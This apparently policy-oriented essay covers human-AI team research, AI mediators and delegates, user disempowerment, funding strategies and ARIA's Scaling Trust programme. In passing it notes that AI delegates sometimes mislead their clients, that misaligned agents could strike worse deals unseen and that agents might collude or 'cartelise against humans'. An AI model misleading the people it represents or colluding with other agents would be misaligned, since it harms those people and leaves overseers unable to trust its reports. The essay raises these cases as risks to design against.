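*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI that does a job best is also best at helping someone else do it. On seven realistic work tasks, each model either produced the work itself or wrote advice for a weaker worker. On five of the seven, the model that did the task best was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any model.

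The "worker" was another AI model, though, and a panel of AI models judged the results. A person might ignore bad advice that a weak model follows. But the finding supports Douglas's suspicion that developers who try to build the best replacement won't automatically build the best assistant.

Kulveit and his co-authors propose a fuller test with human programmers. Participants would fix real problems in open-source software under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Besides counting solved problems, testers would record whether participants were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test participants without AI help before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything.

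Such a test costs much more than running a model on stored questions, and people differ in skill and motivation. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest testing early versions on simulated users and using real people only for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulations probably miss much of people's tiredness, bias and emotion. Simulated tests of an AI mediator would therefore probably leave out much of what makes disputes hard.

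### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known review of human-AI teams. It combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Both reviews report Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

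| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, did better alone than the two did together.

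Two experiments described in the 2024 review suggest a reason. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

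The pattern held across the 2024 review. Teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Teams also did worse than the stronger partner at choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better at creating things such as text and images, but that gain (+0.19) could have been due to chance.

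The 2026 review covers far more studies, with 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. Only 171 of those, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything. Medical research has the same weakness. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 121 of 140 evaluations favoured teams, but the comparison was with people working without AI.

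How people and AI share the work probably matters. In the 2026 review, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This correlation may not be causal, because researchers may have divided the work on tasks that suited being divided. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks covered just 30 papers at each stage.

People may also need time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Participants in most of the experiments never learned whether their answers were right. When participants got this feedback along with the AI's explanations, human–AI teams tended to outperform either partner alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. Negotiators who never learn how their deals turned out lack this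 feedback too.

These averages are a poor guide to whether people should make their own agreements. Whether two parents should alternate weekends depends partly on what they want, so an AI can't be more accurate than they are in the way it can be about whether a hotel review is fake. Low team scores are a reason to give the AI more of the factual and routine work, such as checking calendars and travel times, and leave the decision to the parents.

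### How long people will add something

One way to forecast the end of the complementary period is to repeat centaur evaluations with each new model. The post *Cyborg evals* suggests plotting the scores of the AI alone and the human-AI team over time. When the two lines meet, people no longer improve on the AI's score in that field.

Signs from the labour market and AI companies are mixed. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but it also found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may be complementing experienced workers while replacing the beginners who would have succeeded them. If so, the period in which AI complements human workers could end partly because too few people have had the chance to become experts.

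Anthropic's figures for its own research point to a faster change. The company said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is weak evidence about other companies and even weaker evidence about other professions. Kulveit and his co-authors cite an Anthropic index that classifies 52% of tasks in its users' conversations as helping a person rather than automating the work, up from 47% in 2025. Both figures could be right if AI is taking over research at the companies that build it while most customers still work alongside it.

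### The argument under Douglas's post

In the comments on Douglas's list, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he didn't see why making AI more complementary would help. If full automation arrives soon, such work delays it slightly or makes people more productive for a short time beforehand. He also thought the best way to help people was probably to improve AI's general abilities, which would also improve the systems that replace them. Even if people became more productive, AI companies might keep most of the control.

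Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come eventually. But he called the period when people using AI can outperform AI alone a "particularly crucial window for doing useful things", and wanted it to start earlier and last longer. He also suspected that developers build general-purpose agents because such agents are an obvious target, and that better ideas for interfaces would draw away some of that effort.

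They disagree about how much the work that improves human-AI teams also improves AI alone. Suppose a team scores 20 points more than AI alone, AI alone improves by 10 points a year, and the team improves by 5. The gap closes in four years. If better interfaces raise the team's progress to 7 points a year, the gap takes nearly seven years to close. But if the same work also raises the progress of AI alone to 12 points a year, the gap again closes in four. Greenblatt expects most of the improvement to carry over. The results of *CentaurBench* are some evidence against this, since the best replacements weren't usually the best assistants, but a much stronger generation of models could be better at both.

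Another commenter argued that replacing people is worth more than assisting them. Suppose a self-driving lorry can handle 90% of a journey but needs a driver in the cab for the rest. The haulage company still pays a driver for the whole trip, so most of the savings come only when the lorry can handle everything. On this view, firms will keep pushing for full automation however good the assistants become. The argument is convincing for haulage but less so for an agreement between neighbours, because a settlement that neither of them has considered may not last.

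In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) doubts the value of making people who work with AI more productive in general, because businesses already have huge incentives to do that. One of his main proposals is to give everyone an AI representative that is loyal to them and as capable as anyone else's. It would advise them, pursue their interests and warn them if, for example, voters were losing control of their government. He thinks this would resolve most of the problem if it came early enough. He also likes AI tools for contracts and coordination, but thinks they are hard to advance now.

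Greenblatt and Douglas therefore disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt opposes general productivity tools, while Douglas also wants delegates and better ways to coordinate. A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about keeping people economically relevant, replied to Greenblatt that progress in how people use machines depends heavily on who happens to work on it. He suggested that computers might be much harder to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived. If he is right, a small group could make more difference by designing a good mediator than by slightly improving AI's general abilities.

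Another commenter doubted that representatives would save anyone, because if robots can do everything a labourer can do, even a brilliant representative has nothing to offer in exchange for the labourer's share. A representative helps people use whatever power they have, but it doesn't give them a job, a vote or property. Timing therefore matters, because a representative can get much better terms for workers who could still strike than for workers nobody needs.

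### When the tool does the part that mattered

AI mediators and delegates can also replace human work. If two sisters' AI delegates work out overnight who should look after their father, the sisters may miss the conversation in which one would have learned that the other was exhausted.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, offers a way to tell harmless delegation from harmful delegation. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars isn't disempowered if she still gets where she wants to go.

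By this standard, forgetting how to haggle over a second-hand car matters much less than losing the ability to tell whether a deal suits you. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment for a public consultation. If the comment misstates her position, she has been disempowered, even though she could have written a better one herself. An AI representative could repeat that mistake in a hundred consultations.

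The researchers used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some people asked for the exact words to send to a partner, apparently sent them, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times in one conversation. A few later regretted messages they had sent and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

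These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did next. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though that might reflect changes in who left ratings. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its mediator on customer satisfaction could teach it to take over decisions that people would later wish they had made themselves.

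Skills can also fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that experienced doctors at Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who practised without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

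Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on negotiation or political discussion. If those skills fade in the same way, people will find it harder to notice when a delegate represents them badly, just as they rely on it more. Citizens who have stopped arguing with each other may also be harder to organise when the government ignores them.

### Keeping the decision with the person

When offered different kinds of AI help with trading, people liked an adviser better than a delegate that acted for them. But a right to decide is worth little if people always approve what the AI suggests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contains a warning against keeping a human merely "ceremonially 'in the loop'". For two parents dividing the school holidays, an AI mediator could do several things to keep the decision theirs:

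- Ask each parent to write down what matters most before showing any proposal. Kulveit and his co-authors cite an experiment on writing in which an AI that commented on people's drafts helped beginners, while one that wrote the drafts made experts' work worse, because they stuck too closely to its text.
- Do the calculations and check the dates, but offer several different schedules and explain what each parent would give up.
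- Answer "Is he being unreasonable?" with a question about what she needs from him. In the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, the AI instead gave verdicts on people it had never met, such as calling them toxic.
- Ask both parents after the holidays how the schedule worked, so that they and the mediator learn from the result.
- Encourage them to settle small changes themselves, and step in only if they get stuck.

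All this takes more of the parents' time, and some will prefer a tool that just gives them a schedule, which may be fine for swapping one weekend. For bigger decisions, a developer should measure more than satisfaction. It could randomly assign some families to an AI mediator that asks questions and others to one that writes the plan, then compare how well the families in each group handle their next disagreement without AI.

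## Choosing which tools to speed up, and how

Parents who want an AI mediator that asks questions instead of writing the plan for them may find that nobody sells one. A charity, a government or an AI company could pay for such a tool, but none of them can pay for everything, and some tools for reaching agreements could do real harm. A funder therefore has to estimate what would happen without its money and who would use the tool.

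### Why a few months could matter

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published the main argument for acting early at the research group Forethought. They accept that companies will build most of the valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, and find it hard to imagine speeding up an important one by decades. But money and staff take time to reach new opportunities. Outside help might gain only weeks or months for an application that is obviously profitable or fashionable, but many months or even years where profits are small or few people have thought of the idea.

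They think such gains are worth having because AI is changing quickly. When a new generation of models makes a tool possible, a team that already has the data, the software and willing users can release it at once. Gaining a few months could also mean that the defence against a dangerous capability arrives before the capability rather than after it.

How much a speed-up is worth depends on how close the race is. Suppose AI inspectors could enforce a ban on a new weapon, but only if they arrive before it does. Let *L* be the inspectors' lead in months, which is negative if the weapon comes first. Nobody knows *L* beforehand, but suppose it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and a standard deviation of 12 months. Then

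$$P(L > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{12}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Bringing the inspectors forward by six months adds 6 to *m*:

| Expected arrival of the inspectors | Chance of arriving first | Chance with a 6-month speed-up | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months after the weapon | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 12 months after | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
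| At the same time | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 24 months before | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Speeding up a tool by six months gains over four times as much in an even race as it does when the tool will probably be two years late. A late tool can still be worth funding if the disaster it might prevent is more than four times as bad. The lead should also be measured from the day people start using the tool. Even if the inspectors work perfectly and are ready first, they achieve nothing until a government agrees to admit them.

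In this calculation, delaying the weapon by six months would help as much as speeding up the inspectors. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring the speed-up. First, speeding up a tool needs less agreement. Suppose ten companies promise to hold back a dangerous technology, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise. One breach is enough to end the delay, and there is only a 35% chance that all ten hold back. If ten groups instead try to build a protective tool, and each has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Second, hardly anyone objects to better protective tools, while people working hard on a technology tend to resist attempts to slow it.

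Acting without permission is also risky. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful tool to be safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The argument for going ahead alone is therefore strongest for tools that would be hard to abuse.

The two strategies can also support each other. Companies can't yet check whether a rival has slowed down, so faster work on inspection could make a delay possible later.

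Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and that more than half might do so later. They point out that many people can work on different tools in parallel, whereas people who go into politics often compete for a few influential positions. But they don't derive the 30% from anything, and the right number surely depends on how many good projects there are.

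### Finding what holds a tool back

Forethought's advice is to identify the bottleneck first, because a better AI model doesn't help a tool that nobody trusts.

The main constraint on AI mediation tools may be a lack of data. Developers would want records of real disputes that show what each side privately wanted and whether the agreement lasted. These records are rare because mediation is confidential, but a funder could pay mediation services to collect them with both sides' consent. The Habermas Machine's reward model, which learned from people's own rankings, shows how much specialised data can achieve.

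Benchmarks can attract developers from other work, and automatic scoring lets a model improve by practising. Forethought suggests creating a benchmark for negotiation tools. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a short project in which Samuele Marro and colleagues studied whether AI agents can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for interacting. But a badly chosen benchmark can do damage. For example, a mediator scored on how many people sign an agreement may learn to wear them down. Forethought thinks a prize for better benchmarks could sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

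Scaffolding is ordinary software built around a model. It divides a job into steps, gives the model tools and checks its work. The program that stops Maria's delegate from selling her piano for less than £300 is an example. Scaffolding takes little effort to write, but the next model may not need it. Forethought would still pay for scaffolding that helps during a critical period, or that produces data that stays useful afterwards.

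Computing power will matter more as AI takes over research, because progress in a field will then depend on how many chips are working on it. The British government already allocates some to start-ups, offering each one it supports up to a million hours of AI chip time, about what 114 chips provide in a year of continuous use (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*). The first recipients work on things like drugs and computer chips, but a government could reserve a share of its chip time for testing AI arbitrators or inspectors.

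The remaining obstacles have little to do with AI itself:

- Interfaces: a tenant is more likely to use a mediator if she can photograph her landlord's letters and explain the problem aloud in her own language.
- Trust: a tenants' union and a landlords' association could test the same mediator and publish what they find. Some users will also insist on good privacy protection before they type anything.
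- Adoption: a trade association could add an AI arbitration clause to its standard contract. The slow start of the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator probably had little to do with the quality of its model.

Work on any of these can still be wasted. Suppose a charity brings a mediation tool forward by twelve months, which would raise its chance of arriving in time from 50% to 84%. If a company then drops its plans for a similar tool, the real gain might be three months, and the chance would rise only to 60%. New technology can also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought recommends choosing work that companies neglect and that AI can't soon do by itself. Asking real families six months later whether they have kept to their agreement meets both conditions.

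### Paying for what everyone can use

Shared formats and published tests are the clearest public goods among these tools, so they are also the ones that need outside money most. Suppose a government wants a free mediator for tenants and landlords and has £1 million to spend. It could do any of the following:

- Give a university a grant to build one. This suits work whose result nobody can describe in advance, but the money is gone if the project fails.
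- Offer a prize to the first team whose mediator passes an independent test. The government pays only for success, and teams it has never heard of can enter. But they have to support themselves in the meantime, and some will try to beat the test without building a good mediator.
- Promise to pay £50 for each of the first 20,000 disputes in which an approved mediator helps the parties reach an agreement that they are still keeping six months later. This is an advance purchase commitment. It costs nothing if nobody delivers, and it rewards actual use.
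- Buy the tool for its own courts and councils, which is public procurement.

In 2009, governments and a foundation used advance purchase to encourage companies to supply poor countries with pneumococcal vaccines, promising $1.5 billion. The method works best when a funder can define success precisely, which is possible for "an agreement that both sides still keep" but not for "a fairer public debate".

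Britain is now trying procurement for AI. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the first competitions under the scheme. It offers upfront payments where appropriate, because small companies often lack the cash reserves and track record that public contracts require. By December the scheme had reached £180 million, and Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* named the first two winners. According to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*, Arondite won £3.1 million to help the armed forces use AI on the front line, and Doubleword won £2 million to run AI models for the government on British computers.

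Neither contract is for a coordination tool, but the method would suit one. The companies keep the intellectual property, which gives them a reason to invest but means others can't freely copy the result. A government that bought a deposit arbitrator this way could let the company keep its code but still require public test results and an open format for evidence, both of which competitors could use.

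### ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA, the British research agency, combines grants and prizes in Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal securely with each other on behalf of their users. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides an agent's job into four parts. Suppose Maria wants the buyer to pay before collecting the piano, and doesn't want to reveal her address until then. Her agent would have to:

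1. Find out these requirements and turn them into a precise security policy.
2. Negotiate a shared policy with the buyer's agent.
3. Choose or design the software that carries it out, for example by holding the payment and releasing the address at the right moment.
4. Give her a report that she can check.

ARIA expects to spend most of its effort on the second and third parts. That may leave too little for the fourth, because delegates sometimes mislead their own clients, and a trustworthy report is the main protection against this.

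The programme assumes that coordination can improve separately from intelligence and alignment, "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents", as ARIA puts it. This is plausible for Maria's address, because the software withholds it whatever the agent intends. It is less plausible for the price, because no protocol lets her find out that a badly aligned agent accepted £350 when the buyer would have paid £450.

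The call offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. ARIA planned to support three research centres, four to six teams building tools, and four to twelve research teams. The research includes mathematical definitions of AI security and ways to verify physical facts, such as whether a sensor reading is genuine. ARIA wants most results to be open source. Competitors may keep their work private during a contest, but ARIA will ask them to publish it afterwards, including any trained models, unless that would be unsafe.

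The prizes are for an Arena, which ARIA describes as a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while "red teams" earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. Agents get separate scores for completing their tasks and for respecting their security policies. Both scores are necessary because an agent could keep every secret by refusing to talk to anyone, but it would then sell nothing.

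ARIA has initially set aside £8 million for prizes, including £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and £1 million for the best performer of each season. If a season lasts a quarter, as the programme's plan implies, this would pay for about six seasons. ARIA also argues that it can provide neutral ground that no AI company could. Rivals might suspect an AI company of choosing challenges that its own product does well, and would have less reason to suspect ARIA of favouritism.

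There is little to judge so far. ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects early 2027. In an even race, this delay of roughly half a year would cancel the whole gain from a six-month speed-up. ARIA lists fourteen short preliminary projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. One, at the University of Cambridge, dealt with cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data, which could help a clothing maker show where its cotton comes from. Another, at Imperial College London, worked towards automated tests of how AI agents interact.

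ARIA has also chosen projects from its first full call, but it probably signed most of the agreements in the second half of the year. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists its contracts and grants above £25,000 from April to June, and the only one for Scaling Trust is £27,800 for community building. The same document includes plans for a further £10 million call, shared with ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

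Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, reported that ARIA had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects, some of which had set up British subsidiaries only days or weeks before. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. Where a team is based matters to British taxpayers, but it has little bearing on whether the team produces a public good. Publishing the results matters more, because ARIA doesn't normally take shares or intellectual property rights in the companies it funds.

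### Whether this would speed up dangerous AI

People who think AI is already moving too fast may worry that better applications will speed it up further. Forethought replies that the effect depends on how close a tool is to core AI research. It expects a negotiation assistant to have a very small net effect. Such a tool could bring very powerful AI sooner by creating excitement and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work.

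Automated research is different, because a system that runs safety experiments could probably help to run other kinds. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the other preparations people could have made in the time lost. Suppose a project brings the inspectors forward by six months and the weapon forward by two. In an even race, the inspectors' chance of arriving first rises from 50% to 63%, rather than the 69% it would reach if the weapon's date didn't change, and people have two months less for other precautions. If the project brings both forward by six months, the chance stays at 50% and people have six months less to prepare.

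Scaling Trust includes some of each kind of work. A standard format for reports to users would hardly affect general AI progress. But ARIA also hopes for agents that design new security protocols on their own, and the top level on its scale is a system that invents cryptographic methods and discovers new kinds of vulnerability. These are general research skills, and attackers would want them too. ARIA acknowledges that speeding up autonomous systems nobody can interpret could be dangerous, but argues that AI agents are coming anyway and will need secure ways to deal with each other. That is a good reason to build these security tools, but the argument that a technology is coming anyway could justify speeding up almost anything.

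### Tools that also help cartels and plotters

People can use a tool for reaching agreements to agree on anything. Forethought warned in 2025 that some of these tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Pricing agents already show how this could happen in markets, and the stakes are higher in politics.

Suppose ten army officers would have to act together to overthrow a government, and the organiser has to approach each of them without knowing their loyalties. If each officer has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, it stays secret only 35% of the time. If a private matching service that tells the officers only whether all ten are willing lowers each officer's chance of reporting the plan to 2%, it stays secret 82% of the time.

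Citizens who want to resist the coup face much the same problem. Each would join a protest if enough others did, but fears being the only one. The same matching service could help them, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

Forethought's later design sketches therefore call for "defence-favoured" coordination tools, which help society protect itself more than they help people who would abuse them. The authors expect that speeding up some versions would do more good than harm, partly because the public could use them to organise against the abusers. But they aren't yet confident which designs qualify, and they haven't seen a convincing analysis. For now, a funder can't use "defence-favoured" as a standard for accepting or rejecting proposals, though it could usefully pay someone to develop one.

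Group size may be a good place to start, because plotters depend on secrecy among a few people, while public campaigns benefit from being large and visible. A pledge service could publish the text of every pledge, require at least a thousand signatures and hide the signers' names until it reaches that number. Tenants could use it to organise a rent strike, but it would be useless to ten officers plotting in secret. The same rules would make a mediation tool useless to two divorcing parents, so each kind of tool would need its own rules.

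Another safeguard is a record of what delegates say to each other, which a competition authority could open with a warrant. This would make price-fixing riskier, but it would also give a bad government a way to read its opponents' negotiations, so the safeguard depends on courts refusing warrants for that purpose.

Open-source tools make all such rules harder to enforce. ARIA lists the risk that agents which have learned cryptography could "collude and cartelise against humans". It plans an oversight board for the Arena's challenges, a ban on uses that could lead to surveillance, and a default delay of 60 days before publication, with longer embargoes for security flaws. But once the code is public, a cartel can delete the part that keeps records. Keeping the code secret would avoid this, but it would give whoever controlled the tool an advantage over everyone else.

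Different parts of the technology probably need different treatment. Bias tests and evidence formats are worth publishing, because a criminal gains little from them. Secret matching is safer as a supervised service that can enforce a minimum group size and refuse suspicious requests. A skilled group might still build its own version, but that would take work, and the group would have less reason to trust the result.

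### Threats and promises that nobody can take back

Tools for making binding commitments carry a separate danger, which is that they can make extortion work. Suppose Northland can close a pipeline that Southland relies on, which would cost Southland 50 and Northland 10. Northland demands 30 and threatens to close the pipeline if Southland refuses. Southland can normally refuse, because carrying out the threat would cost Northland 10 and gain it nothing. But if Northland gives control of the valve to an AI system that will close it unless Southland pays, and that nobody can override, refusing costs Southland 50 and paying costs 30, so Southland pays.

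Southland could protect itself by committing first, and publicly, never to pay. It could also prepare its own threat. Each country then has a reason to commit before the other, and before it has thought carefully. If both make incompatible demands at the same moment, both systems carry out their threats and each country loses 60. Forethought mentions this kind of race to extort as a reason for caution about commitment tools.

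Yet the same technology could prevent wars. A rising state that could irrevocably promise to keep sharing disputed land would remove its declining neighbour's reason to attack now. It is hard to tell such promises from threats by their wording, because "we will keep the pipeline open if you pay 30" could be either a threat or an ordinary sales contract. It would be better to let a commitment take effect only after everyone it affects has agreed to it. The declining state would accept its neighbour's promise, but Southland would never agree to be threatened. Northland could still use its army to make Southland sign, but the tool wouldn't have made that military threat more believable.

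Consent doesn't prevent lock-in, in which people bind themselves before they know enough to choose well. Suppose that in 2030 every government agrees to a formula for dividing the resources of space and gives AI systems permanent power to enforce it. If the formula turned out to rest on a mistake, people born later would still be bound by it.

An expiry date would help, but a state that fears its rival's strength in ten years gains little from a promise that lapses after five. The best compromise may be to allow long commitments on narrow matters, such as not attacking a neighbour, and to require regular renewal of broad ones, such as those on who owns what. The agreement should also specify who can suspend enforcement if the AI makes an obvious error.

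### Scoring the tools

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means most feasible, most neglected, most beneficial or most open to abuse. Automated research has no score because its score would depend on the research topic.

The best way to score a tool is to multiply its neglect by its benefit, because funding even a very useful tool achieves nothing if companies would have built it just as soon. On that measure, AI inspectors come first with 20, followed by neutrality proofs and bias tests with 16, and AI delegates come last with 3. But inspectors are far from ready, and a government could use them against its own citizens. Neutrality proofs and bias tests are the better first investment because they are more advanced and much harder to abuse. Inspectors need several years of research funding, and each project should include safeguards against surveillance. The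 low score for delegates applies to the ones that companies will sell anyway. A good free delegate for tenants would be much more neglected, so public money would make more difference there.

| Tool | Feasibility now | Neglect by the market | Benefit | Potential for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediators | 4: they already draft joint statements better than untrained people | 3: companies can charge the parties, but not the bystanders who also gain | 3: many disputes have no mediator, though nobody has shown that the agreements last | 2: the parties can refuse, but an operator could tilt thousands of proposals |
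| AI delegates | 4: they have completed small sales of real goods | 1: buyers and sellers will pay for an advantage | 3: they save time, but some of what one side gains the other loses | 4: they may collude, and people don't notice when theirs is worse |
| AI arbitrators | 2: the main service still relies on a human to decide | 2: arbitration providers and law firms can sell them | 4: strangers could trade more safely if small disputes were cheap to settle | 3: decisions bind the loser, and one trick could work in many cases |
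| Private disclosure | 3: exact proofs work, but researchers keep breaking secure chips | 3: cloud and cryptocurrency companies pay for the technology, but few pay for common record formats | 4: it can reveal the facts that make bargaining fail | 4: it also hides the talks of cartels and plotters |
| AI inspectors | 2: prototypes have checked software and single chips | 4: the main customers are governments, which would have to agree with their rivals first | 5: they could make agreements about weapons and AI enforceable | 4: changing one question can turn inspection into surveillance |
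| Neutrality proofs and bias tests | 3: an operator can prove which open model decided, but not that nobody planted a bias | 4: published tests help everyone, and developers gain little from bad results | 4: people need them before they can trust an arbitrator or inspector | 1: the main risk is false confidence in a biased system |
| Tools for very large groups | 4: Polis and Community Notes already work at scale | 4: a city can't resell a better consultation | 3: the benefit depends on whether the authorities act on the result | 3: fake accounts can distort the outcome |
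| Binding commitments | 2: AI agents that write their own contracts do poorly when the parties' positions differ | 3: cryptocurrency companies build simple versions, but hardly anyone builds them for treaties | 4: they could prevent conflicts that come from promises nobody can enforce | 5: they make threats believable and mistakes permanent |
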